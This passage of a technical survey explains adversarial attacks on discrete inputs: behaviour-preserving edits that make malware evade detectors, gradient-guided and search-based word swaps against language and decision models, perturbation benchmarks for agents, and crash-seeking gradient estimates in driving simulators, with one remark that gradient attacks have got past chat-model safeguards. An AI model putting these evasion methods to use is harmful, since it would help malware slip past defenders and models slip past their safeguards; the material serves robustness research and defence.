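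*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of real objects the problem space and the set of number lists the feature space. A feature mapping, φ, turns an object into its numbers. Finding an object that has a given list of numbers is the inverse feature-mapping problem. This can fail because no suitable object exists, as with the counts (1, 1, 1), which no working version of the temperature program has. It can also fail because the numbers don't identify a single object. Many programs share the counts (1, 0, 1), including one that prints the highest temperature instead of the average.

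How useful the gradient is depends on φ, the mapping from an input to its features. If the features are an image's pixel values, the attacker can apply the gradient directly, because changing those values changes the picture. If a network computes hidden features from the pixels, φ can't be inverted but is differentiable, so the attacker can propagate the gradient back through φ to the input. If the features are counts of the calls in a program, φ is neither invertible nor differentiable, so the attacker can't rely on the gradient alone to find a new program.

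### What counts as a small change to a program?

Programs use API calls to request operating system services. On Windows, WriteFile writes to a file, ReadFile reads from one, and RegSetValueEx writes a value to the registry, the system's database of settings. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, ask whether replacing WriteFile with ReadFile or with RegSetValueEx would be the smaller change. There is no natural answer, because ReadFile performs a different operation on the same medium, while RegSetValueEx performs a similar operation on a different medium. In a one-hot encoding, replacing WriteFile with any other call has the same L2 size, 1.41.

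Either change would probably also break the program, since a program that reads where it should write no longer does its job. *Exploring Adversarial Examples* (2018), a paper on malware detection, had already objected that attacks built for image classifiers don't apply to program files, because the meaning of the input prevents arbitrary changes.

Rosenberg and colleagues add that a program's path can depend on its input, so a change has to work for every input the program may receive. Unlike pixels, which are all equally easy to change, features also differ in how hard they are to alter safely, and an L0 or L2 distance does not account for this difference.

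### Four requirements on the changed program

Pierazzi and colleagues start from the attack on numbers alone. If x is the original feature list and f is the margin by which the model still prefers an answer other than the attacker's target (the same margin as in the Carlini-Wagner loss), the attack is to

minimise f(x + δ), subject to: δ obeys Ω,

where Ω is the set of rules on features. It succeeds if f falls below zero. In the app-store example, f is the score s.

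The attack on real objects searches for a sequence of edits, T, to the program z. Pierazzi and colleagues place four requirements on it.

The first is that T uses only available transformations, which are edits the attacker can carry out. For instance, the tester might be able to add code but not remove it. The second is that the edited program preserves the original's behaviour. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues use a set of tests and require the edited program to give the same result as the original on each one. Here a test might supply ten temperatures and compare the printed averages.

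The third requirement, plausibility, usually needs a human judge. A chart of the temperatures would look natural in this program, but a hundred invisible rectangles would not. The last requirement is robustness to preprocessing. If the store deletes code that never runs, and does so before counting anything, a drawing call hidden in that code no longer affects the score. In symbols, the requirement is A(T(z)) = T(z) for every preprocessing step A that the attacker expects.

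Call the four requirements together Γ. The full problem is then to

minimise f(φ(T(z))) = f(x + δ + η), subject to: T(z) satisfies Γ.

The new term, η, stands for the side-effect features, the changes in feature values that come from making the program valid and not from the attacker's plan. In the example, the attacker plans to add one drawing call, δ = (0, 1, 0), and the side effect is one more library, η = (0, 0, 1).

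Pierazzi and colleagues compare η to a projection because it moves the planned list of numbers to one that a real program can have. PGD's projection only has to clip each pixel to a known range, but nobody can write Γ as a formula, so the attacker generally can't compute η in advance. η also follows no particular direction of the gradient and can help or hurt the attack. The same edit can have different side effects in two programs. For example, a program that already draws charts needs no new library, so η is zero.

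A larger change can sometimes outweigh the side effect. Two drawing calls need only one graphics library, so the temperature program's counts become (1, 2, 2) and its score falls to −1.5. The classifier now labels the program a game, though it is still an office tool that prints the average.

### When an attack on the numbers implies an attack on the program

Pierazzi and colleagues prove a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for fooling the model. A program can fool it only if some feature change δ that obeys the constraints Ω gives f(x + δ) < 0. This becomes sufficient if, for every δ that obeys Ω, the attacker also has a valid sequence of edits T with φ(T(z)) = x + δ. The attacker can then set the features to any permitted values without side effects, as with the pixels of an image.

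The first condition makes feature-space tests useful to a defender. A proof that no permitted list of numbers fools the model also covers every program, provided Ω doesn't exclude anything a real program could do. A distance limit usually would exclude some programs, because a rewritten program can end up far from the original. But a successful attack on the numbers, like (1, 1, 1) above, doesn't prove that any program can fool the model.

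The sufficient condition is stronger than an attacker needs, because one reachable list is enough. The tester could not reach (1, 1, 1) but did reach (1, 2, 2). Pierazzi and colleagues also note that an attacker who can control some of the features exactly can limit the search to those.

As with other searches, failing to find an adversarial program does not prove that none exists. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that an iterative attack is not guaranteed to find an adversarial program in any finite number of attempts, even when one exists.

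Gradients can still guide such a search. Pierazzi and colleagues describe two kinds of search. Problem-driven search tries edits and learns from the results, much as genetic search does on records. Gradient-driven search looks for real edits whose effects roughly follow the gradient. Their gradient-driven search on Android apps fooled the classifier with every app that their editing software could process without an error, even when a defence forced the search to change more features. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) is right that feature extraction rules out FGSM-style attacks on the files themselves, but an attacker who knows the model can still use its gradient to choose among edits.

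### Training on cheap examples

Valid adversarial programs take a long time to make, and adversarial training needs many of them. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) examines whether quick-to-make, unrealistic examples can replace them. In its malware tests, PGD took 0.002 seconds to produce one example, while a realistic attack that edited the file and ran it to check its behaviour took 45.3 seconds.

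They studied three tasks. For text, the cheap attack misspelt words and the realistic one replaced them with synonyms. For botnet traffic, the cheap attack was PGD and the realistic one was FENCE, which also follows the gradient but updates related fields together so that every rule holds. For malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, a genetic search over edited files. In each case they trained one model normally, one with cheap examples and one with the same number of realistic examples, then attacked all three realistically. These are the shares of attacked inputs that each model still classified correctly:

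| Task | Normal training | Cheap examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.2% | 43.21% |
| News topics | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

Examples that take little compute to generate gave full protection on botnet traffic, some on text and almost none on malware. The paper's discussion gives 99.70% for the botnet case instead of 100%. Adding more of these examples didn't help. Four times as many misspelt sentences never gave as much protection as the synonyms, and raising the number of malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 did not change the result.

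Training on examples that obeyed written rules wasn't enough for malware either. Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained a model on examples from MoEvA2, the genetic search used on loan records, with rules drawn from the file format and from real files. All the examples obeyed these rules, but the model scored only 75.75%, slightly below a normally trained model. The rules did not guarantee that a working program had those feature values.

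### Why the three answers differed

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by where the examples lie. They used cosine similarity to compare the directions in which the two attacks moved an input, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles. The average was 0.89 and 0.92 on two of the text datasets and between 0.88 and 0.97 on botnet traffic, but only 0.39 on malware. On botnet traffic, both attacks also changed the same feature most, a total of bytes sent.

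They also compared how far the attacks moved each input. Their measure, aggressiveness, divides the distance to the adversarial example by the distance to the nearest real example that the model correctly places in the target class. On malware, PGD averaged 0.02 and AIMED 42.26. The published table gives AIMED a standard deviation of 0 and MoEvA2 one of 629.34 around an average of 0.02, which is impossible with a sample of that size, so the table probably swaps the two standard deviations. If so, a few extreme files may account for AIMED's high average.

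The direction of the attacks explains the failure on malware better than it explains the difference between the text and botnet tasks. The text attacks were about as well aligned as the botnet attacks, yet protection on the text task was only partial. Dyrmishi and colleagues' explanation is that the synonym examples spread over a wider region that the misspellings never reached.

The botnet result also has a simpler explanation. FENCE and PGD both follow the gradient through the same features, so it isn't surprising that training on one helps against the other. No one tested an attack that edits real traffic. The accuracy figures count only botnet examples, so a model that labelled all traffic as botnet would score 100%. The study's ranking measure stayed almost unchanged after PGD training, but it doesn't count the false alarms the model raises at its working threshold.

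In the malware test, the target was a random forest, which has no gradient. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore ran PGD on a separate neural network and used the resulting examples to retrain the forest. The failure could have come from that substitution rather than from the examples' lack of realism.

### Later tests of the same question

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, April 2026) tests a neural network that reads each program as an image and adapts every month to new malware. PGD could run on the detector's own gradient, so no substitute was needed. Against the undefended detector, PGD succeeded on 100% of the malware in the test, while an attack that made behaviour-preserving changes to real files succeeded on 13%.

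Training on PGD examples cut PGD's success rate to as low as 3.2%. But it gave no consistent protection against changes to real files, and at two of the three false-alarm limits nearly all of these models were at least as easy to fool as the undefended one. Training on changed files cut the success rate of file changes to about 5% but left PGD's at 100%. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to how the changes are spread, since PGD alters every pixel a little while an edit to a file alters a few places in the image.

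This supports the 2022 malware result, and this time a poor surrogate can't be the reason. But the 13% figure is specific to this detector, since the same file-changing attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against another network that reads raw bytes.

Training on realistic adversarial examples was also practical when the examples were made only from the current month's labelled malware, which took about half an hour per update on 30 parallel workers. Adding examples made from the older training files took another 17.66 hours, lowered the attack's success rate only from 5.1% to 3.2%, and made the detector miss far more ordinary malware.

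Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *How to train your antivirus*, also trained on changed programs. They used a model design from a commercial antivirus product and found adversarial training "not applicable out of the box". It is uncertain how far any of this applies to other detectors. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, argue that earlier studies varied factors in isolation, such as the realism of the examples or the model's confidence in its wrong answers, and often relied on weak tests. They built a framework, Rubik, to vary such factors systematically.

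### Features that an attacker can only increase

The limits on editing a program can also help the defender. Suppose the app store wants to stop games from passing as office tools, and developers can add code but can't remove what makes a game work. The number of drawing calls can then rise but not fall. If a higher count can only raise the "game" score, adding code can't change a game's label to "office tool". The *proportion* of calls that draw would be a bad feature, because a developer could lower it by adding other calls.

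Gimenez and colleagues generalize this argument. They call a detector robust if, whenever it scores a program P at or above the alarm threshold, it also does so for every program P′ that the available edits can produce from P. A detector is robust to changes of any size if no edit can lower any feature and no increase in a feature can lower the score. They also prove a converse, that any robust detector can take this form with suitable processing of the features.

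The guarantee can greatly reduce accuracy. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features that are hard to reduce and compared them with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand. Detection below is the area under the ROC curve, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. Robustness is the share of 200 detected malware files that the model still detected under every one of eight attacks, each limited to a minute.

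| Features | Model | Detection | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| EMBER | Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| EMBER | Neural network, score can only rise | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| 40 chosen | Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| 40 chosen | Neural network, score can only rise | 69.0% | 100% |
| EMBER | ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |

The third row shows that restricting the score does not help if attackers can lower the features. The random forest on the 40 features has no guarantee, but it loses little detection and resisted nearly every attack.

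ERDALT, the system in the last row, learns which features to combine. If an edit replaces one call with an equivalent call, the count of the first call falls by one and the count of the second rises by one, so their sum stays the same. ERDALT looks for weighted sums that none of the known edits can lower, then passes them to a network whose score never falls when the sums rise. No sequence of known edits can therefore lower the score.

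The proof assumes that training has included every feature change an edit can cause. To simplify the task, Gimenez and colleagues suppose that an edit has the same effect on every program. This simplification fails for side-effect features. For example, adding a drawing call also adds a library to the temperature program but not to a program that already draws charts, so training a detector on only one of them would not cover the full effect of the edit on the other.

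## Words and tokens as discrete choices

Editing text is easier than editing a program in one respect: a person can type almost any sequence of words, so the attacker's choice nearly always corresponds to a real input. But the attack also needs small steps to be meaningful and the correct answer to stay the same, and both are difficult with text. Suppose the driving scenario is given as the sentence "A cyclist is 20 metres ahead and the light is red." No word is a small step from "red" towards "green", and replacing "red" with "green" reverses what the car should do.

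A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers usually hundreds or thousands long, in a table. Training tends to place the embeddings of words with similar uses near one another. The rest of the network is differentiable, so the loss has a gradient with respect to each embedding. But the table has only one embedding per token, and the points between embeddings don't correspond to any token.

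### Where a gradient step lands

Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The current word is at (0, 0), and the attacker may replace it with word A at (1, 0.5) or word B at (0.2, −0.6). The gradient at the current word is (2, −1).

An FGSM step of 0.1 moves the embedding to (0.1, −0.1), which does not correspond to any word. The nearest word is the original, at a distance of 0.14, while B is 0.51 away and A is 1.08 away. Converting the point to the nearest word therefore restores the original text, much as rounding an image's pixel values can undo a small change to them.

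A step larger than 0.25 helps only partly, because the nearest word is then always B. FGSM never reaches A because it follows only the signs of the gradient. Repeated steps of 0.1 don't help if the attack converts the result to a word after each one, since it returns to (0, 0) every time.

HotFlip, which Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018, avoids these in-between points by scoring only real words. It estimates how much each swap would raise the loss by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two embeddings:

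- A: 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0.5 = 1.5
- B: 2 × 0.2 + (−1) × (−0.6) = 1.0

A single gradient can rank the whole vocabulary by estimated increase in loss, and here it ranks A highest. But these estimates get worse with distance, and A is 1.12 away, about eight times the length of the FGSM step. If the loss flattens out on the way to A, the true increases might be 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B, which would make B the better swap.

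### Gradients as a shortlist

An attacker can guard against such errors by using the gradient only to propose swaps and then running the model on each one. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, do this with models that give a text a score. Some of these models rank passages for a search engine, and others are reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during its training. The search works as follows:

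1. Use the gradient to propose 16 edited versions of the text.
2. Compute the model's actual score for each version.
3. Keep the best 16 and propose 16 further edits to each, which gives 256 candidates.
4. Score them all, keep the best 16 again (at most 8 of them from the previous round), and repeat for up to 512 rounds.

The attack succeeds if an irrelevant passage reaches first place or if a rejected answer outscores the preferred one. Exact scoring corrects mistakes in the shortlist's order, but it can't recover a good swap that the gradient estimate left out. The search can require more than 130,000 scores for one text, and Tamber and colleagues found that smaller budgets could make a model look more robust than it was.

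The same search can run without a gradient by using a masked language model, which predicts a missing word from the words around it, to propose the swaps. These swaps tend to read more naturally because they fit the context.

Gradient steps that land between words are still useful for training. The network accepts any list of numbers as an embedding, so a developer can apply PGD to the embeddings and train the model on the result without converting it back to text. Tamber and colleagues report that, as with malware, training against one kind of attack often gives little protection against others, but that a combination of methods worked better. Gradient-guided attacks have also got past the safeguards of chat models.

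### Probabilities in place of words

Relaxation makes small steps possible by replacing each choice of word with a set of probabilities. In the *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack*, or PCAA, Xu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, start with a list of permitted words for each position, such as the original word and its synonyms. The attack gives every word on each list a probability. It then looks for the probabilities π that

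maximise the average loss of texts drawn from π, subject to: the chance that a drawn text differs from the original in ε or more words is at most δ.

A probability can move from 0.50 to 0.51, so the attack can now follow a slope. But the number of changed words still moves in whole steps. Xu and colleagues replace it with a smooth penalty. If pᵢ is the probability of keeping the original word at position i, the attack maximises

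average loss − λ × max(0, Σ(−ln pᵢ) − ζ),

where ζ is an allowance and λ sets the price of exceeding it. A word that the attack keeps with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one that it keeps with probability 0.1 adds 2.30.

This penalty doesn't exactly match the number of changed words. Keeping one word with probability 0.1 means 0.9 changes on average and adds 2.30 to the penalty. Keeping three words with probability 0.7 each also means 0.9 changes on average, but adds only 1.07. The penalty therefore favours spreading the chance of a change over several words.

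Drawing a word at random also blocks the gradient, and PCAA gets around this with a method called Gumbel-Softmax. It adds random noise gⱼ to the logarithm of each word's probability and then computes

xⱼ = exp((ln πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp((ln πₖ + gₖ)/τ).

Suppose three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise is 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3. With the temperature τ at 1, the formula gives the blend (0.37, 0.54, 0.09). With τ at 0.1, it gives (0.02, 0.98, 0.00), which is almost a definite choice of the second word. The noise makes the choice random, while the formula remains differentiable in π. PCAA averages the gradient over several draws, adjusts the probabilities and repeats. At the end it draws real words, so its output contains only permitted words, although the search scored blends that do not correspond to any real text.

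Xu and colleagues compare the computation required by PCAA with that of four searches that first pick the most influential words and then look for replacements. The table applies their formulas, ignoring constant factors, to a text of 50 words with 10 options each. The PCAA figure is based on 10 draws in each of 20 rounds.

| Method | Model runs, up to 3 changes | Model runs, up to 5 changes |
|---|---|---|
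| Test each word, then try every combination | 1,500 | 100,500 |
| Test each word, then change one at a time | 530 | 550 |
| Rank words by gradient, then try every combination | 1,001 | 100,001 |
| Rank words by gradient, then change one at a time | 31 | 51 |
| PCAA | 200 | 200 |

Xu and colleagues report that PCAA succeeds more often than the one-at-a-time searches and needs much less computation than trying every combination. It can process many texts at once, which makes it practical for adversarial training, though other methods may need less computation, as the fourth row shows.

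PCAA draws each word independently, so it can produce contradictions where words have to agree. Suppose an attack on "the light is red, so the cars have stopped" has a 50% chance of changing "red" to "green" and a separate 50% chance of changing "stopped" to "started". Half of the time it will change only one of the two words, and the sentence will contradict itself. A list of permitted words for each position can't prevent this, just as limits on each field of a loan record can't enforce the instalment formula.

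### Searching by spelling, synonym and paraphrase

Many attacks on text use no gradients. The benchmark *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) ran eight such attacks against Jev, a decision model that TypeSafe AI introduced in September. A decision model takes an instruction and a description of a situation, then returns a choice, a yes-or-no judgement or a score. The tasks include routing customer requests, judging whether a robot arm has a secure grip, and making simulated driving decisions.

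The attacks used Jev's output probabilities or scores to guide their edits. The table shows results for six of these attacks on 98 film-review questions that Jev had answered correctly. The "checked" column counts a success only if two other models still gave the original correct answer after the edit. The last column averages results over the film reviews and three other datasets.

| Attack | What it edits | Success | Checked success | Queries per text |
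|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | Characters anywhere | 94.9% | 59.2% | 5,756 |
| DeepWordBug | Characters in influential words | 22.4% | 18.4% | 115 |
| SememePSO | Combinations of words | 64.3% | 13.3% | 2,027 |
| TextFooler | Influential words | 30.6% | 12.2% | 329 |
| PromptAttack-S2 | Whole sentences, by paraphrase | 8.2% | 6.1% | 16 |
| SCPN | Whole sentences, by grammatical pattern | 12.2% | 1.0% | 11 |

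In one review, Charmer changed "god awful" to "god aiful", and Jev's probability for the correct answer, "negative", fell from 100% to 12%. Three of the five other models in the main comparison also changed their answers.

Charmer led partly because it made 50 times as many queries as DeepWordBug. But searching clearly finds more failures than ordinary rewording. When Lan and colleagues made four paraphrases of each review without any feedback from Jev, at least one fooled Jev in only 2% of cases. Repeating the unchanged question eight times produced no errors.

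Across all tasks, at least one attack succeeded on 69.7% of the questions that Jev had answered correctly before the check, and on 36.6% after it. Lan and colleagues then gave the same edited texts to the five other models without further search. The attacks succeeded on 38.9% to 51.9% of questions before the check, and on 12.5% to 22.5% after it.

### Does the edited text have the same answer?

The check removed nearly half of the successes on Jev, and it removed far more of the synonym swaps than of the misspellings. On the robot-arm task, the success rate fell from 80.8% to 3.8% for TextFooler, which swaps synonyms, and from 48.7% to 33.3% for DeepWordBug, which misspells words. This is probably because a reader can still recognise a misspelt word, whereas a near-synonym may describe a different situation. For example, "the cyclist slowed" and "the cyclist stopped" are close in meaning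 but imply different safe speeds for the car behind.

In the driving task, Lan and colleagues also directly altered sensor readings such as speed, distance and signal status. They kept the values within fixed limits and updated any summary that depended on them, so the description stayed consistent. These changes caused errors on 14.0% of 93 questions, or 8.6% after the check. No text attack exceeded 3.2%, which was also the error rate when Jev received the unchanged questions eight times.

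The check can reject valid edits or accept invalid ones. A checking model may make the same mistake as Jev on a misspelt word, which would cause a genuine success to be discarded. It may also answer wrongly for reasons unrelated to the edit. One task is to predict whether a market price will rise or fall, and a capable model can easily be wrong about the original text too. If two checkers each answered 80% of unedited questions correctly and made their mistakes independently, they would reject 36% of harmless edits. Conversely, both may still give the old answer after an edit has removed the reason for it.

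For the final test set, GPT-5 compared each text with its original and rejected changes to facts, quantities or intent. Human reviewers made the final decision on every text edit. The sensor changes went through only the two-model check, because their numbers are supposed to change. Human review is a stronger safeguard than the automatic check, but Lan and colleagues don't report how often the reviewers agreed, so it's hard to say how reliable their review was.

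Lan and colleagues tested 30 models on the final set of 141 edits, and all were less accurate on the edited versions than on the originals. Jev's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 27.0%, and OpenAI's decision service fell from 91.4% to 77.9%. The selection favoured edits that had fooled several of the first six models, and the attacks were built on Jev, so these figures don't measure how the models would do on typical text. The attack success rate counts only questions that a model answered correctly before the edit, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is accurate. The lowest rate, 11.4%, belonged to a small model that answered only 49.6% of the unedited questions correctly.

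### Rewording an agent's instructions

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, often with software tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as agents on general research tasks and airline customer service. For each task, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of the instruction. The robustness score is the accuracy on the paraphrases divided by the accuracy on the original wording, capped at 1. If accuracy falls from 60% to 48%, the score is 0.8.

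Most models coped well with technical faults, such as tools that timed out or returned data in a new format. Their sensitivity to rewording varied much more, and the newest models were only modestly better. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, because a paraphrase leaves the task unchanged while a broken tool is a real obstacle.

Since no one searched for the most harmful wording, the study measures natural variation rather than resistance to attack. Some of that variation may have nothing to do with the wording, because the agents often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on another with identical instructions, even with the usual source of randomness in their output turned off where possible.

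An answer key can also be wrong before anyone edits the question. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including incorrect answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

### Missing, extra and incorrect information

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) goes beyond rewording and changes the information an agent receives. It edits one of four things: the user's request, the written procedure, the record of earlier conversation, or the description of the available tools. Each edit removes something necessary, adds something irrelevant, or introduces an error, which makes 12 kinds of edit.

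A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chooses and writes each edit. A separate model checks that the edit changes only one of the four parts, that the goal is the same, that the task is still solvable and that the software still runs. If any check fails, the edit goes back for another attempt. When an edit removes information the agent needs, the test may add a simulated user who supplies it if the agent asks.

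AgentPerturb tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, applying all 12 kinds of edit to every task. On APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and legal work, the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0, a relative loss of 21.8%. On Toolathlon, which tests the use of software tools, it fell from 25.0 to 18.4, a loss of 26.4%. The losses on APEX-Agents ranged from 2.5% for Kimi-K3 to 46.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

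Small differences between models mean little here. Each model attempted each unedited task once, so a single Toolathlon task is worth four points. Claude Opus 5 fell by less than that on Toolathlon, from 32.0 to 28.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also one of the ten models tested, and it may have handled its own edits more easily than the other models did. It lost only 4.4% on APEX-Agents, but 24.7% on Toolathlon.

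The size of an edit did not reliably predict how much harm it did. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description cut the success rate by 21.1 percentage points, while removing a tool cut it by 5.3. A missing tool soon becomes obvious, but a tool with a false description still runs without an error message. These figures are only suggestive because they come from 19 edits of each type, on different mixes of tasks.

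In one task, the agent had to calculate how much value a company would add by buying another. The correct answer was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars. The edit deleted the figure 17.1 from the earlier conversation, but the figure still appeared twice in a document that the agent could open. The agent neither looked for it nor asked, and answered 4.5 × 466 = 2,097.0. In 27 of the 30 cases where DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved the original task but failed the edited one, its written reasoning showed no doubt about any value or conclusion.

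The edit did not change the correct answer to that question, because the missing number was available elsewhere. Other edits are less clear, such as the team's example in which the software branch named by the user changes from "main" to "release". An agent that then works on "release" has followed the request, and its work is wrong only if something else in the task shows that the user meant "main". The checking model has instructions to reject any edit that makes a different answer correct, but Xu and colleagues describe no human review of its decisions. An unknown share of the measured losses could therefore come from agents that correctly followed an altered request.

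## Traffic scenarios and gradients through simplified simulators

A written driving scenario changes by a word or a number. In a simulator, the same scenario plays out over many seconds, and a tester can attack it by steering one of the other cars. Steering and acceleration vary smoothly, so a small change still gives a meaningful scenario, such as one where the car turns its wheels one degree further. The gradient is difficult to compute because the steering change affects the other car's motion, then the images the tested car receives, then the decisions of its driving software, and finally its own motion. The gradient has to pass back through all of these steps.

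### From the steering to the crash

Suppose the test car is turning left across a junction while the tester controls an oncoming car. Each link in the table takes its input from the links above it.

| Link | What it computes | State of the derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Kinds of road user, number of cars, colour of the light | None, because these are discrete choices |
| Controls to motion | The oncoming car's path | Smooth in a simple motion model, often unavailable in a full simulator |
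| Motion to picture | What the test car's sensors receive | Available for a simple map seen from above, missing or very expensive for cameras and lidar (laser ranging) |
| Picture to plan | The path that the driving software chooses | Available in a neural network, missing in hand-written rules, misleading where the software picks the best of several paths |
| Plan to motion | The test car's own path | As for the oncoming car |
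| Motion to outcome | Crash or no crash | Zero, except at the boundary between a crash and a near miss |

The chain rule multiplies the derivatives along a route, so a single zero derivative makes the whole product zero. Every route to a crash ends in the last row. The gradient attacks below do not vary the first row and fix the number of attacking cars or painted shapes in advance.

### The derivative of a crash

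Let θ be the distance in metres by which the oncoming car intrudes into the test car's path, with θ = 0 at first contact. Small disturbances shift that distance by a random amount w, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The outcome is 1 (a crash) if θ + w ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

At θ = 0, half of all runs end in a crash. If the car intrudes another 10 centimetres, the share rises to about 54%. The slope of the crash probability at θ = 0 is the height of the bell curve there, 1/√(2π), or 0.399.

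Differentiating individual simulator runs can miss how the probability of a crash changes with θ. Each run's outcome is a step function of θ, so a tiny change in θ doesn't affect whether the run ends in a crash. The derivative is therefore zero in every run, and so is the average over a million runs. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, use this step function to show that averaging the derivatives of individual runs can be biased, in which case adding runs doesn't bring the average closer to the true slope. They study how to train robot controllers, but a search for crashes needs the same slope.

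The missing 0.399 comes from runs that change from a miss to a crash. Moving θ from 0 to 0.01 changes the outcome of about 0.4% of all runs from 0 (a miss) to 1 (a crash), and 0.004 divided by 0.01 is 0.4. The derivative of a single run leaves this out because it reflects only an infinitesimal change in θ, which is too small to move any run across the boundary.

Many simulators replace such jumps with steep ramps, but gradient estimates from a finite batch of runs can still be wrong. Suppose the outcome rises from 0 to 1 over a ramp one centimetre wide. The derivative is 100 on the ramp and zero elsewhere. About 0.4% of runs land on the ramp, and the long-run average derivative is correct, at 0.399. But a batch of 100 runs has a 67% chance of missing the ramp entirely. The estimated slope is then exactly zero with no spread, so a tester who judges the estimate by its spread will trust it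 completely. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. A narrower ramp is more realistic but makes the problem worse.

### Estimating the slope from outcomes

An estimator that uses only the outcomes avoids the bias. The tester runs the scenario with random disturbances, multiplies each outcome by its disturbance, divides by the variance of the noise, and takes the average. With a variance of 1, four runs might give:

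| Disturbance w | Crash | Outcome × w |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Yes | 1.2 |
| −0.5 | No | 0 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 |
| −0.8 | No | 0 |

The average is 0.375, and its exact expected value is the true slope, 0.399. Coming this close with four runs is luck, since the typical error would be about 0.29. Crashes happened when the disturbance pushed the car further in, so the estimate points in that direction. Robotics researchers call this a zeroth-order estimate because it uses no derivatives. They call the average of the runs' own derivatives a first-order estimate. Reinforcement learning has long used the zeroth-order estimate under the name REINFORCE.

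The zeroth-order estimate works with hand-written driving rules, real cameras and yes-or-no outcomes, but it is noisy. If the outcome were simply θ + w, every derivative would equal 1, so a single run would give the exact slope. The zeroth-order estimate at θ = 0 would instead average samples of w², which have a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. Suh and colleagues also derive a bound on the zeroth-order variance that grows with the number of control values per time step multiplied by the number of time steps. This product is in the hundreds for a long scenario with several cars.

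Which estimate works better depends on the problem. In one of Suh and colleagues' experiments, one block had to push another to a target, and the simulator modeled the contact between them as a spring. The first-order estimate led to a better solution when the spring was soft, but the zeroth-order estimate did when the spring was a hundred times stiffer. In a game where a paddle had to bounce balls to a target, the controller trained on first-order gradients still missed many of the balls.

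### Mixing the two estimates

One can also combine them, as

α × (first-order estimate) + (1 − α) × (zeroth-order estimate).

The usual choice of α gives more weight to the estimate with less variance. It sets α = V₀/(V₀ + V₁), where V₀ and V₁ are the zeroth-order and first-order variances. In the crash example, the first-order variance is zero, so α is 1 and the mixture uses only the first-order estimate, which is wrong.

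Suh and colleagues therefore limit α according to how much the two estimates disagree. They require e + αB ≤ γ, where B is the disagreement, e is the possible error of the zeroth-order estimate and γ is the largest error the user will accept. If B = 0.399, e = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, the largest permitted α is about 0.25, and the mixture gives a slope of about 0.30 instead of zero. When there are too few runs for e to fall below γ, the method uses the zeroth-order estimate alone. In the experiments with jumps, the method found solutions as good as those found with the zeroth-order estimate, sometimes slightly faster.

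In a reply, *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) question how much this matters in practice. They object that the limit γ needs tuning for every task and that a noisy zeroth-order estimate is a poor check on the first-order estimate. Their test compares the variance of the outcomes with the variance of the derivatives. On a smooth function, large variation in the outcomes has to come with some variation in the derivatives. In the crash example, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25, so the test at its usual setting requires a derivative variance of at least 0.35. The measured value is zero, so the test rejects the first-order estimate.

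Onoda and colleagues also tried standard robot-control tasks without testing for jumps, weighting the two estimates by variance separately at each time step. They report strong results and conclude that noise was the main obstacle in these tasks and bias a minor one. But a robot's reward is usually the sum of many small quantities, while a crash either happens or doesn't. Bias probably matters more in a search for crashes, unless the tester replaces the crash with a smoother measure.

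### KING and the bicycle model

KING, a method from 2022, does replace it. Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, in *KING*, attack driving software in CARLA, a widely used open driving simulator, by changing the steering and acceleration of the cars around it. CARLA's own physics provides no gradient, so they compute the motion with a kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as one front wheel and one rear wheel and ignores tyre slip. In a common textbook form, each time step Δt updates the position (x, y), heading ψ and speed v:

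- x ← x + v·cos(ψ)·Δt
- y ← y + v·sin(ψ)·Δt
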